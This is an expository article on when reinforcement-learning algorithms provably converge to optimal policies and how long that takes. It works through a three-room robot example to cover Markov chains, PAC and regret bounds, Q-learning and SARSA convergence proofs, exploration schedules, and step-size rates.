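# When reinforcement learners provably find the best policy, and how long it takes

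## Policies, Markov chains and what a guarantee can promise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over time it should learn to pick the actions that bring the most reward. Engineers use the method to play games, control robots and, in recent years, train language models. Usually nobody can show in advance that the training will work. But theorists have proved that some learners, in any environment that meets certain conditions, will explore enough to end up behaving optimally or nearly so. Some of these theorems bound the number of steps this takes. Others hold only in the limit of infinitely many steps, so a learner can satisfy the theorem and still perform badly after any practical amount of training.

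### A robot with three rooms

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action.

A robot moves between three rooms in a row, A, B and C, using two actions, "on" and "back". "On" moves it from A to B and from B to C, and leaves it in place in C. "Back" moves it from C to B and from B to A, and leaves it in place in A. Choosing "back" in A gives a reward of 0.2, choosing "on" in C gives a reward of 1, and every other choice gives 0. To get from either rewarding room to the other, the robot must take two steps without reward.

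A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its value in a state is the expected sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), the discount horizon, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. With γ = 0.9, it is 10 steps. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe an equivalent interpretation in which the agent collects undiscounted rewards in a world that ends with probability 1−γ after every step. Many papers call 1/(1−γ) the "effective horizon", but the section on Atari games uses that name for a different quantity.

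The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted reward from taking that action once and following a given policy afterwards. Q* is the Q-value under the best policy. It is the only solution of the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action in the state that follows. For the robot at γ = 0.9 one can solve the equation by hand. Staying in C for ever pays 1 per step, worth 1/(1−0.9) = 10, and the other entries follow backwards from there.

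| Room | Q* of on | Q* of back |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 7.49 |
| B | 9 | 7.29 |
| C | 10 | 8.1 |

The action *on* has the higher entry in every row, so always choosing it is the best policy. This result depends on the discount factor γ. Walking from A to C and staying there is worth γ²/(1−γ), while staying in A is worth 0.2/(1−γ), so staying in A is best when γ is below about 0.45.

Anyone who has the transition probabilities and rewards can compute this table. A learner starts without them, so it has to visit the rooms and estimate the entries from the transitions and rewards it observes.

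### From a policy to a Markov chain

Once the policy is fixed, the probability of moving from s to s′ is the sum over actions a of π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a). The robot's path is then a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one.

Suppose the robot chooses back with probability 0.9 in every room. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.2 behaves this way while its estimates wrongly rank back as best everywhere, because it takes a random action with probability 0.2, and half of those random actions are also back. From A, the robot stays with probability 0.9 and moves to B with probability 0.1. From B, it moves to A with probability 0.9 and to C with probability 0.1. From C, it moves to B with probability 0.9 and stays with probability 0.1.

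This chain is irreducible, meaning that it can reach every state from every other. It is also aperiodic, meaning that the possible numbers of steps between visits to a state have no common divisor larger than 1. The chain would be periodic if the robot chose "on" in A, chose "back" in C, and tossed a coin in B. The robot would then be in B at every second step, so the probability of finding it there would alternate between 0 and 1. A finite chain that is both irreducible and aperiodic is called ergodic.

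Every irreducible finite chain has a single stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that one more step leaves unchanged. These probabilities are also the long-run shares of time that the chain spends in each state. For the robot that mostly goes back, the shares are 81/91 for A, 9/91 for B and 1/91 for C. In the long run the robot must cross from A to B as often as from B to A, and 81 × 0.1 = 9 × 0.9. If the chain is ergodic, the probability of being in each state at time t also converges to these shares, wherever the chain starts. The mixing time is the number of steps until the probabilities are close to the shares. For this robot, after five steps from any of the three rooms, every probability is within one percentage point of its long-run value.

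A short mixing time doesn't mean the chain explores well, though. This chain settles in about five steps, after which it spends 1% of its time in the only room worth visiting.

### Which states a learner can reach

Different policies in the same MDP give different Markov chains. Under the best policy, the robot passes through A and B once and then stays in C forever. A and B are then transient states, which the chain visits only finitely many times, and C is recurrent. Never returning to A does no harm if the MDP is already known, but a learner that settles too early on such a policy may never find out about the rest of the MDP.

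Theorists therefore classify MDPs by what their policies can do. The most convenient kind is ergodic under every policy. The robot's MDP is of this kind if the floor is slippery and each action moves the robot the wrong way one time in ten. The robot then eventually reaches every room under any policy, so a learner explores the whole MDP whatever it does.

The robot's ordinary floor is a communicating MDP, which means that for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) credits the concept to Bather in 1973. It is a much weaker condition, because some policies can still get stuck. A robot that chooses back in A and on in C can get stuck in two separate places, depending on where it starts. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) tests whether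 this can happen in a deterministic MDP by looking for two cycles that share no state, such as the loops at A and C. The communicating condition also doesn't limit how many steps a route takes. It could take a billion, so the bound for UCRL2, discussed later, needs a measure of distance between states, called the diameter.

Now suppose that both actions in A lead to B, and that taking the action *back* in B leaves the robot in B. The robot can never return to A, but it can still move between B and C. This MDP is weakly communicating, meaning that all states lie in one closed set and can reach one another, except for states that are transient under every policy. Every policy leaves A for good, so the best long-run average reward is still 1 per step.

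Finally, suppose A is a pit that gives a reward of 0.2 per step whatever the robot does, and the rest of the corridor is as it was at first. Choosing Back in B is now an irreversible mistake that lowers the best achievable value from 9 to 0.2/(1−0.9) = 2. The pit is a trap, a set of states that the agent cannot leave and in which the achievable reward is lower than it was before entry. The best long-run average reward now depends on the starting state, and is 1 from B or C and 0.2 from A. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) points out that in MDPs of this general sort, a single trajectory may not supply data from all the relevant states. Random exploration makes this worse, because a robot that keeps trying both actions in B will eventually fall into the pit with probability 1.

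*A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) proves a lemma about random exploration in communicating MDPs. If some policy makes the chain irreducible, then so does every policy that gives each action a positive probability, because it can take any step the first policy can, though perhaps with a tiny probability. Q-learning, the first of the cases, relies on this result.

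The literature uses "ergodic MDP" for two of these classes. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) requires that every stationary policy (one that does not change over time) give an irreducible and aperiodic chain. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give a nearly identical classical definition that doesn't require aperiodicity. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, require only that some policy can get from any state to any other, which is the communicating property. The robot on its ordinary floor is an ergodic MDP under Cohen and colleagues' definition but not under the other two. From here on, "ergodic" alone describes a chain, and MDPs are called "ergodic under every policy" or "communicating".

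Baumann and colleagues use "ergodic" in a third sense, which applies to rewards. They call a reward process ergodic if the average over many parallel runs equals the average over one endless run. In their example, a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk per trip that someone destroys the robot, while a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages more points per trip, about 89 against 80, but a robot that keeps taking it will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

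### Waiting times

If an event has probability p on each independent try, it takes 1/p tries on average to happen. Call this average T. There is always a first try, and with probability 1−p the wait then starts over, so T = 1 + (1−p)T, which gives T = 1/p. The robot on the direct route therefore lasts until its hundredth trip on average. By then it has completed an average of 99 deliveries worth 90 points each, or 8,910 points in all. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip.

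If an event has probability p on each try, the average wait is 1/p tries, but for small p there is about a 37% chance that the event still hasn't happened by then. Reducing that chance to δ takes about ln(1/δ)/p tries, which is 4.6 times the average wait when δ is 1%. Logarithms of 1/δ appear in the bounds of later sections for a similar reason.

The second fact concerns Markov chains, where successive steps are not independent. If a state in an irreducible finite chain has long-run frequency μ, the chain returns to it every 1/μ steps on average, because it makes about μN visits in N steps. The chain does not need to be aperiodic. For example, the three-room robot that mostly goes back spends 1/91 of its steps in room C, so it returns there every 91 steps on average.

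The first visit can take longer than that. Oliveira (2021), in lecture slides on random walks, separately defines the hitting time as the expected number of steps from a given start to a given target. Starting in A, the robot needs two "on" choices in a row to reach C, which takes 110 steps on average. Both numbers are not a problem with three rooms. The section on long chains covers what happens with more.

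A learner can be guaranteed to visit every state infinitely often and still take years to collect enough samples from one of them. Suppose it visits a state once in a million steps and needs a modest 100 samples there. For a reward that is 0 or 1 with equal chance, 100 samples still leave a standard error of 0.05. Collecting them takes about 100 million steps, or a little over three years at one step per second. If the samples must come from an action that the learner takes there only one time in ten, it needs a billion steps. Making the standard error ten times smaller multiplies either figure by a hundred.

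### Four promises

The oldest kind of guarantee is convergence in the limit, which means that with probability 1 the learner's estimates approach Q* as the number of steps goes to infinity. Such a guarantee gives no information about how long learning takes. If a learner has a theorem of this kind for communicating MDPs, the theorem remains true even if the learner is changed to choose back for the first 10¹⁰⁰ steps and only then start learning normally. This is because the limit does not depend on any finite stretch of training, including the longest that a person could ever run.

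A sample-complexity bound does contain a number, and it usually takes the PAC ("probably approximately correct") form. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, states this form for a learner that outputs a policy. With probability at least 1−δ, the policy's value is within ε of the best after a specified number of episodes, where an episode is a run of H steps after which the environment resets. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, instead count the episodes in which the learner's policy is more than ε worse than the best. With probability at least 1−δ, that count stays below a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

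A polynomial bound can still be large. With S states and A actions, Steier gives the best possible worst-case rate as SAH³/ε² episodes, up to constants and logarithms. For three states, two actions, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 600,000 episodes. The bound has to cover the hardest MDP of that size, with noisy transitions and nearly equal rewards. The robot's corridor is much easier, and a child would find room C in a few tries. A large bound is therefore weak evidence that a particular problem is hard, but a small bound guarantees that few episodes are enough wherever its conditions hold.

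A PAC bound also doesn't limit how long errors smaller than ε can continue. A learner can be ε/2 worse than optimal in every episode forever and still satisfy the bound. Dann and colleagues note that many PAC algorithms stop learning once they have a policy within ε of optimal.

Regret is the reward lost so far compared with having followed the best policy from the start. If it grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, the average loss per episode goes to zero, and for many problems the achievable rate is about √T. Regret includes the reward lost during exploration, which a guarantee on the final policy alone does not. But regret is a total, so a √T bound does not rule out severe mistakes that recur forever. For example, a learner that does the worst possible thing in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and behaves perfectly in all the others, has regret of order √T. Dann and colleagues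 point out that a treatment program with an optimal regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst treatment.

Dann and colleagues prove that the two guarantees conflict even in two-armed bandits, which are MDPs with one state and two actions. No learner can have both a finite PAC bound for small ε and expected regret that grows more slowly than T on every two-armed bandit. A finite PAC bound forces the learner to eventually give up on the arm that looks worse. With some small probability, misleading early draws make it give up on the better arm, and its loss then accumulates without end. Dann and colleagues avoid the conflict by asking for regret bounds that hold with high probability instead of in expectation, and by bounding the number of ε-mistakes for every ε at once, which they call Uniform-PAC. They show that a Uniform-PAC bound of the usual form implies both convergence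 to optimal policies with probability at least 1−δ and regret of order √T. Ordinary PAC and regret bounds do not imply convergence.

Asymptotic optimality is the guarantee for learners in environments that need not be finite MDPs and may never reset. The strong form, which Cohen and colleagues define following Lattimore and Hutter, requires the gap between the best achievable value and the learner's value to go to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. The weak form requires only that the running average of the gap go to zero. Neither form limits how long this takes. In a bandit whose two arms pay off with probability 2/3 and 1/3, a strongly optimal learner must choose the better arm with probability approaching 1, while a weakly optimal one may keep returning to the worse arm as long as the share of steps it spends there goes to zero.

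Asymptotic optimality measures the best achievable value from the learner's current history, including whatever has already gone wrong. If the robot in the corridor with the pit chooses back in B on its first move, the best achievable value is then 2. Every policy achieves it, so the gap is exactly zero and the robot counts as optimal from its second step on. But its regret against the best policy from the start grows by 0.8 per step forever. Cohen and colleagues' theorem on destruction, discussed later, is about agents that meet this standard.

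## Q-learning: convergence when every action keeps being tried

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his doctoral thesis of 1989. A Q-learner keeps a table with one estimate, Q(s, a), for each action in each state. It makes no attempt to estimate the transition probabilities. After taking action a in state s, receiving the reward r and arriving in state s′, it changes a single entry of the table:

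Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ in s′. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves from its old value towards the target in the square brackets.

Suppose the robot in the three-room corridor takes *on* in B and arrives in C, where its highest estimate for any action is 6. The reward is 0, so the target is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. If the old estimate was 3 and α is 1/2, the new estimate is 4.2. The true value is 9, and the target is too low because it depends on the robot's own estimate for C. Since the robot corrects its estimates using other estimates that may also be wrong, it isn't obvious that they ever settle on the right values.

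Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that it does. With probability 1, every entry converges to Q* under these conditions:

- The MDP is finite, and the table has a separate entry for each state and action.
- The rewards are bounded.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the step sizes at successive tries add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

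The usual step size is 1/n at the nth try of an action in a state. The sum of these steps, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, while the sum of their squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, is about 1.64. Step sizes that shrink too fast can leave the learner stuck near its starting guess. With α = 1/(n+1)², for example, the starting guess keeps a weight of (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which stays above 1/2 however many tries follow. A constant step size breaks the condition that the squares have a finite sum. If rewards or transitions are random, the estimate keeps moving by a fixed fraction of each random deviation and never settles.

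Watkins and Dayan call the requirement of infinitely many tries the most important condition, and remark that no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy under a weaker one. When outcomes are random, any finite number of tries can mislead. (R-MAX, discussed later, stops after finitely many tries but may fail with small probability.) The tries don't have to form one continuous run, and the theorem still holds if an experimenter puts the learner in a new state before every step. Storing the estimates in a table also matters, since Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may otherwise fail to converge correctly.

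### Why the estimates converge

Watkins and Dayan's proof turns the learner's history into a card game. Each step is recorded on a card showing the state, action, reward, next state and step size. The cards are stacked with the newest on top, and a card at the bottom holds the starting estimates. To play action a in state s, the player finds the highest card showing a in s and tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α, the step size on that card. On heads, the player collects the card's reward and continues from its next state, using only the cards below. On tails, the player looks further down for another match. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting estimate and stops. The best achievable value of playing a in s equals the learner's current estimate for that pair. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real MDP,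 so its best values approach Q*.

Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, pointed out that the 1992 proof implicitly treats the step sizes as fixed in advance. An entry that the learner doesn't update has step size 0, so fixing the step sizes also fixes which actions the learner tries and when. An ε-greedy learner chooses actions based on its estimates, so the 1992 proof, read strictly, doesn't cover it. Tsitsiklis's own proof allows the choice of action to depend on everything that has happened so far. It combines a contraction, a noise term with mean zero, and the averaging effect of the step sizes.

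The contraction comes from the Bellman equation. Let H be the operation that replaces every entry of a table Q with the right-hand side of that equation, computed from Q instead of Q*. Q* is the only table that H leaves unchanged. If every entry of Q is within D of Q*, then the maximum in each next state is also within D of its true value, and so is any average of these maxima over next states. Multiplying by γ reduces the error to at most γD. For the robot with a table of zeros, the largest error is 10, for *on* in C. Applying H once fills in the immediate rewards, which reduces the largest error to 9.

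This argument tracks the largest error in the table and would not work for, say, the sum of squared errors. H does not always shrink smooth measures of error like that sum, and much of the classical theory of stochastic approximation, the study of noisy step-by-step methods for solving equations, relied on such measures. Tsitsiklis therefore couldn't simply apply that theory.

The learner can't apply H directly, because it doesn't know the transition probabilities and sees only one next state per try. On the slippery floor, for example, *on* in B leads to C nine times in ten and to A otherwise. If the best estimates are 6 in C and 2 in A, the target is either 5.4 or 1.8. The corresponding entry of HQ is the average, 5.04, so the noise is +0.36 with probability 0.9 and −3.24 with probability 0.1. The noise averages to zero at every step, whatever the learner has done before, because the environment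 draws the next state only after the learner has chosen its action.

With step size 1/n, the accumulated noise in an entry is the average of all the noise so far, and it goes to zero much as the share of heads approaches one half over many coin tosses. Tsitsiklis uses a standard lemma that extends this convergence to all step sizes meeting the two conditions.

The proof then sets a series of shrinking upper bounds on the error. Suppose that from some time on, no entry is off by more than 10. The contraction pulls every error towards 9 or less. The step sizes add up to infinity, so this pull alone would eventually bring the bound as close to 9 as needed. The noise averages out, so its contribution eventually stays below 0.25. So from some later time on, no entry is off by more than 9.5. Repeating the argument gives bounds of 9.025, then 8.57, and so on towards zero. *Q-Learning for Reachability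 in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) still uses bounds of this kind to prove convergence in a related setting.

Each stage ends after finitely many steps, but the proof puts no limit on how many. The next section is about that number.

The convergence theorem is well established. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) gives a proof for students that is self-contained except for one outside result. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) verifies convergence in Lean 4, a system that checks proofs by computer, including when the data come from a Markov chain instead of independent draws.

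Good estimates also give a good greedy policy, the policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate. Nanda and Chen include a proof that its value falls short of the optimal value by at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the largest error in the table. At γ = 0.9 that factor is 18. In a finite MDP, though, the greedy policy is exactly optimal once the largest error is less than half the smallest gap between a best action and the next best. The robot's smallest gap is 0.61, in room A, so errors below 0.305 are enough. With the ceilings above, that takes 69 stages. The robot can't tell when it has reached that point, because it doesn't know Q*.

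### Becoming greedy without ceasing to explore

The convergence theorem guarantees that the table converges to Q*, but not that the learner collects high rewards along the way. A robot that chooses every action by tossing a coin satisfies the conditions and learns Q* perfectly. Yet it spends a third of its time in each room and earns 0.2 per step forever, the same as if it had stayed in A. An ε-greedy robot with ε fixed at 0.2 does better. Once its greedy policy is right, it earns about 0.80 per step, but it can't reach the optimal 1 per step unless ε is reduced.

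Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, asked when a learner's behaviour converges along with its table. They call a way of choosing actions "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE) if it takes every action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, and the probability of taking a non-greedy action goes to zero. If a Q-learner explores this way and visits every state infinitely often, its table converges to Q* and its behaviour converges to an optimal policy.

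Singh and colleagues' simplest example is ε-greedy exploration with ε = c/n(s), where n(s) counts the visits to state s and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With m actions, the learner takes any given action at its ith visit to s with probability at least c/(im). Over infinitely many visits, these probabilities add up to infinity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. An extended version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma then shows that the learner tries each action infinitely often with probability 1. The standard lemma isn't enough because it requires independent choices, and here each choice changes the estimates and so the later choices. The extended version instead uses the probability of each try given everything that came before.

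The learner therefore tries every action infinitely often in each state it keeps visiting. The proof that it keeps visiting every state requires the MDP to be communicating. Suppose the learner visited only some of the states infinitely often. In a communicating MDP, at least one action in one of those states leads, with positive probability, to a state outside the group. The learner takes that action infinitely often, so it reaches the outside state infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption. Every n(s) therefore goes to infinity, and every ε goes to zero.

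If ε falls too fast, the robot may never find the reward in C. When it starts in A with all estimates at zero and breaks the tie in favour of *back*, it collects 0.2, and *back* then looks better in A until the robot tries *on*. With ε = 0.5/n, the chance of *on* at the nth visit to A is 0.25/n. The chance that the robot still hasn't tried *on* is 8% after 10,000 visits, but it goes to zero as the visits continue. With ε = 0.5/n², the chance that the robot never tries *on* is the product of 1 − 0.25/n² over all n, which is 2/π, or about 64%. In that case the robot stays in A for ever, although it had a positive chance of leaving at every step.

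*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves the same effect for firms that set prices by Q-learning. If the exploration probabilities have a finite sum, experimentation stops after some finite time with probability 1. If the estimates at that moment favour one price strongly enough, every firm charges it from then on. Each firm's environment includes other learners, so it isn't a fixed MDP, but the reasoning about the sum of the exploration probabilities is the same.

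Boltzmann exploration, which makes actions with lower estimates less likely, can also be GLIE. The probability of action a is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), so a larger β makes the choice greedier. Singh and colleagues set β = ln n(s) / C(s), where C(s) is the current difference between the highest and lowest estimates in s. The action with the lowest estimate then has 1/n(s) times the weight of the action with the highest, so its probability is at least 1/(m n(s)) and the sum diverges as before.

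Convergence also depends on matching the step sizes to the exploration. Rokhlin (2018), in *Robbins-Monro conditions for persistent exploration learning strategies*, considers step sizes that depend on the number of visits to the state, regardless of the action taken there. For convergence, he requires the products of exploration probability and step size to sum to infinity over the visits. Suppose the robot uses ε = 0.5/n(s) and step size 1/n(s). At the nth visit it takes the non-greedy action with probability 0.25/n and updates the estimate with weight 1/n, so the products are 0.25/n² and add up to only 0.41. If the same action stays non-greedy, the robot tries it infinitely often but still can't fully correct its estimate. The usual step size avoids this problem because it depends on the number of times that particular action has been tried in the state.

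The theorem's conditions guarantee success, but many learners succeed without meeting them. Singh and colleagues list systems that always took the greedy action and worked very well, including the best backgammon program of the time and controllers for lifts.

### SARSA and the price of exploration

Q-learning estimates what an action is worth if the learner acts perfectly afterwards. This is the wrong quantity for choosing actions if the learner will keep exploring. SARSA (named for state, action, reward, state, action) instead uses the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the learner actually takes next. Its estimates therefore account for the reward lost through exploration.

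Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a deterministic MDP of three states and two actions, l and r, at γ = 0.9. Taking r in state y exposes the learner to state z, where one of the actions is heavily penalized. A learner that never explores can avoid that action, so r is the better choice in y, worth 75.8 against 74.9 for l. A learner that takes exploratory actions half the time will sometimes take the penalized action, and l becomes the better choice, worth 58.8 against 58.6. Q-learning converges to ranking r above l whatever the exploration rate, while SARSA ranks l above r as long as the learner explores that much. The gap of 0.2 is small, but Singh and colleagues note that it can be larger in other MDPs.

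SARSA's target differs from Q-learning's by γ times the gap between the highest estimate in s′ and the estimate of the action taken there. Under GLIE exploration, non-greedy actions become ever rarer, and because the estimates stay bounded, the expected gap goes to zero. The ceiling argument still holds when the disturbance vanishes, and Singh and colleagues conclude that SARSA also converges to Q* and to an optimal policy.

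Singh and colleagues prove a different result for exploration that never fades, such as ε-greedy with ε fixed. SARSA then converges to the best policy among those that explore at that rate, which is arguably what one wants from a learner that must keep exploring. But the step sizes still have to go to zero. They admit this is somewhat self-contradictory, because in the limit the learner keeps exploring but can't learn from what it finds.

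### One irreducible policy is enough

Much of the later work on how fast such learners converge made stronger assumptions. Nanda and Chen describe a common one, that every policy gives an ergodic chain, with a limit on the mixing time and a minimum long-run frequency for each state that hold for all policies. This largely assumes away the problem of exploration. Some papers make this assumption only for the sequence of policies the learner follows, but then one must know how the learner will behave before applying a theorem about its behavior.

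Nanda and Chen assume only that some policy gives an irreducible chain. The learner never has to follow that policy, or even approximate it. In the robot's corridor, the periodic policy that always leaves A and C and tosses a coin in B satisfies the assumption because it connects all three rooms, even though it never earns any reward.

The assumption that some policy has an irreducible chain is equivalent to the communicating condition. Such a policy can reach any state from any other, so the MDP is communicating. Conversely, a policy that gives every action a positive probability can follow any route that another policy can, so its chain is irreducible if the MDP is communicating. Rokhlin cites the same equivalence.

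Singh and colleagues had already assumed a communicating MDP in 2000, and in such an MDP a fixed ε with suitable step sizes gives convergence to Q* in the limit. Nanda and Chen add a bound for finite times under the same weak condition. Their learner mixes uniformly random actions, with weight ε, and a smoothed version of the greedy choice, in which a small change in the estimates changes the probabilities only slightly. The proof needs this smoothness, so it doesn't cover ordinary ε-greedy exploration, where a tiny change can flip the preferred action, although ε-greedy did converge in one of their simulations.

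In their abstract, Nanda and Chen describe the learner's own policy as converging to an optimal one, which is slightly more than their theorem proves. As they say in the body of the paper, the bound on the policy's loss contains terms that do not shrink with time when ε and the smoothing are fixed. The remaining exploration limits how close the policy can get to the optimum.

### What goes wrong when no policy connects the states

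Nanda and Chen also argue that their condition is necessary. Their example has one action per state, a reward of 1 everywhere and γ = 0, so the correct value of every state is 1. If the chain isn't irreducible, it has a proper subset of states that it cannot leave. If the learner starts inside that subset with a wrong estimate for a state outside it, it never visits that state and so never corrects the estimate, whatever the step sizes.

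The argument is correct, but the failure it shows does the learner no harm. Each state has only one action, so every policy is optimal, and the wrong estimate is for a state the learner never visits. The condition is therefore necessary for learning Q* in every state, from any start, in a single uninterrupted run, but a weaker condition is enough for acting well from wherever the learner ends up.

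This result requires no condition on how the states connect. In any finite MDP with bounded rewards, a Q-learner with suitable step sizes and GLIE exploration eventually stays among the states it visits infinitely often. No action can lead out of this group, by the same reasoning that Singh and colleagues used for communicating MDPs. The Bellman equation for the group therefore involves only states inside it, so Tsitsiklis's proof applies to the group alone. The estimates there converge to Q*, and the learner's behaviour becomes optimal from those states.

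This does not protect the robot from irreversible mistakes. In the corridor where A is a pit, A is the only group of states that the robot cannot leave, so the GLIE robot falls in with probability 1 even though its exploration fades. It then correctly learns that both actions there are worth 2, and it behaves optimally from then on whichever it chooses.

The robot never learns that falling in was a mistake. If all estimates started at zero, its estimate for A was still zero when it took *back* in B, so the target for that action was 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. The action's true value is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. To correct its estimate, the robot would have to fall again, but it can't get back to B. If an experimenter lifted it out after each fall and put it back in B, as Watkins and Dayan's theorem permits, the robot would learn all the values in the corridor, including that *on* in B is worth 9.

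## Q-learning: how long convergence takes

Q-learning can take a very long time to converge even when exploration is not a problem. An MDP with one state and one action is enough to show this, because the learner tries the only state-action pair at every step. Suppose the reward is always 0, so the correct estimate is also 0, but the learner starts with an estimate of 1.

In a problem with one state, one action and zero reward, the correct Q is 0, so the error is Q itself. Each update with step size α and discount factor γ replaces Q with (1 − α)Q + αγQ, which multiplies the error by 1 − (1−γ)α. With the usual step size of 1/n at the nth update, the error after n updates is close to n^(−(1−γ)) times its starting value. At γ = 0.99 that factor is n^(−0.01), so an error that starts at 1 is still 0.81 after a billion updates and takes about 10^100 updates to fall to 0.1. With a constant step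 size of 0.1, each update multiplies the error by 0.999, and the error falls to 0.1 after about 2,300 updates.

The difference comes from how fast the step sizes add up. To reduce the error tenfold at γ = 0.99, their sum has to reach about 230, which is ln 10 divided by 1−γ. Steps of 0.1 add up to 230 after 2,300 updates. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, … add up to roughly ln n after n updates, so they reach 230 only after about e^230, or 10^100, updates. The convergence theorem requires the sum to be infinite, which guarantees that it eventually passes 230 but doesn't limit how many updates that takes.

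With step size 1/n, the estimate is the plain average of all the targets so far. Averaging works well for noisy measurements of a fixed quantity, but Q-learning's targets depend on its own estimates. The early targets are therefore the worst, and the average gives them as much weight as the latest.

The error shrinks in the same way when the reward isn't zero. For example, the robot's action *on* in room C is worth 10 at γ = 0.9. If the estimate starts at 0 and *on* looks best in C from the first try, the estimate takes about 7 × 10^14 tries to come within 0.305 of 10, the accuracy that guarantees a correct greedy policy. At one try per second, that is 23 million years. The robot can act correctly long before then, because the greedy policy depends only on the order of the entries, and estimates that are all too low can still be in the right order.

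### What a constant step size costs

If the reward in the one-state example is instead +1 or −1 with equal chance, the correct estimate is still 0. With a constant step size α, the starting error disappears quickly, but the estimate keeps fluctuating around 0 with a variance of about α/(2(1−γ)). For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the standard deviation is about 2.2.

Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 requires a step size of 0.0002, and each tenfold reduction of the starting error then takes 1.15 million updates instead of 2,300. The standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the step size, while the number of updates needed to shrink the starting error is inversely proportional to the step size. Ten times more accuracy therefore takes about a hundred times as many updates. This is why most of the bounds below have the square of the accuracy in the denominator. Nanda and Chen prove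 a bound of this kind for Q-learning in general, in which the starting error shrinks geometrically and the remaining squared error is roughly proportional to the step size.

A better schedule is 1/(1 + (1−γ)n). *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) compares it with several others. In the example without noise, the product of the factors also equals 1/(1 + (1−γ)n), so a tenfold reduction at γ = 0.99 takes 900 updates. With the noisy rewards, the estimate after many updates is about 100 times the average reward so far. The estimate's standard deviation falls to 0.1 after a million updates and keeps falling.

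| Step size at the nth update | Updates for a tenfold reduction, γ = 0.99, no noise |
|---|---|
| 1/n | about 10^100 |
| 1/n^0.8 | about 230 million |
| 1/n^0.6 | about 83,000 |
| 0.1 | about 2,300 |
| 1/(1 + (1−γ)n) | 900 |

All of these schedules except the constant step satisfy Watkins and Dayan's conditions, so their convergence theorem applies both to a schedule that needs 900 updates and to one that needs 10^100.

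### Linear and polynomial step sizes

In *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) studied larger MDPs and compared the linear step size 1/n with polynomial step sizes 1/n^ω, where ω is between 1/2 and 1. With polynomial step sizes, the convergence time is polynomial in the discount horizon 1/(1−γ). With the linear step size, their bound is exponential in the horizon, and they give a simple example where the learner does take exponentially long, so no better proof could remove the exponential dependence.

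Their bounds are easiest to read in the synchronous setting, where a simulator supplies a fresh sample for every state and action at every update and exploration plays no part. Write ξ for the largest error allowed in any entry of the table, since ε already stands for the exploration probability. For S states and A actions, polynomial step sizes need on the order of

SA [ (1/((1−γ)⁴ξ²))^(1/ω) + (1/(1−γ))^(1/(1−ω)) ]

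samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the cost of averaging out the noise, and the second is the cost of forgetting the start. A larger ω helps with the noise but makes the start harder to forget. Li and colleagues note that ω = 4/5 gives the best dependence on the discount horizon, at which point the bound becomes SA/((1−γ)⁵ξ^2.5).

For the linear step size, they list the bound as 2^(1/(1−γ)) SA/((1−γ)⁴ξ²), again without logarithms. The omission matters a lot here because reducing the error k-fold in the one-state example takes about k^(1/(1−γ)) updates, so the exponent of 2 must also grow with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

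The exponential dependence on 1/(1−γ) comes from the stages of the convergence proof. Each stage slightly lowers the bound on the errors, and the number of stages grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ). With step size 1/n, the number of updates must grow several times over before an estimate loses most of the influence of its earlier values. Each stage therefore takes several times as long as all the previous stages combined, so the total time grows exponentially with the number of stages.

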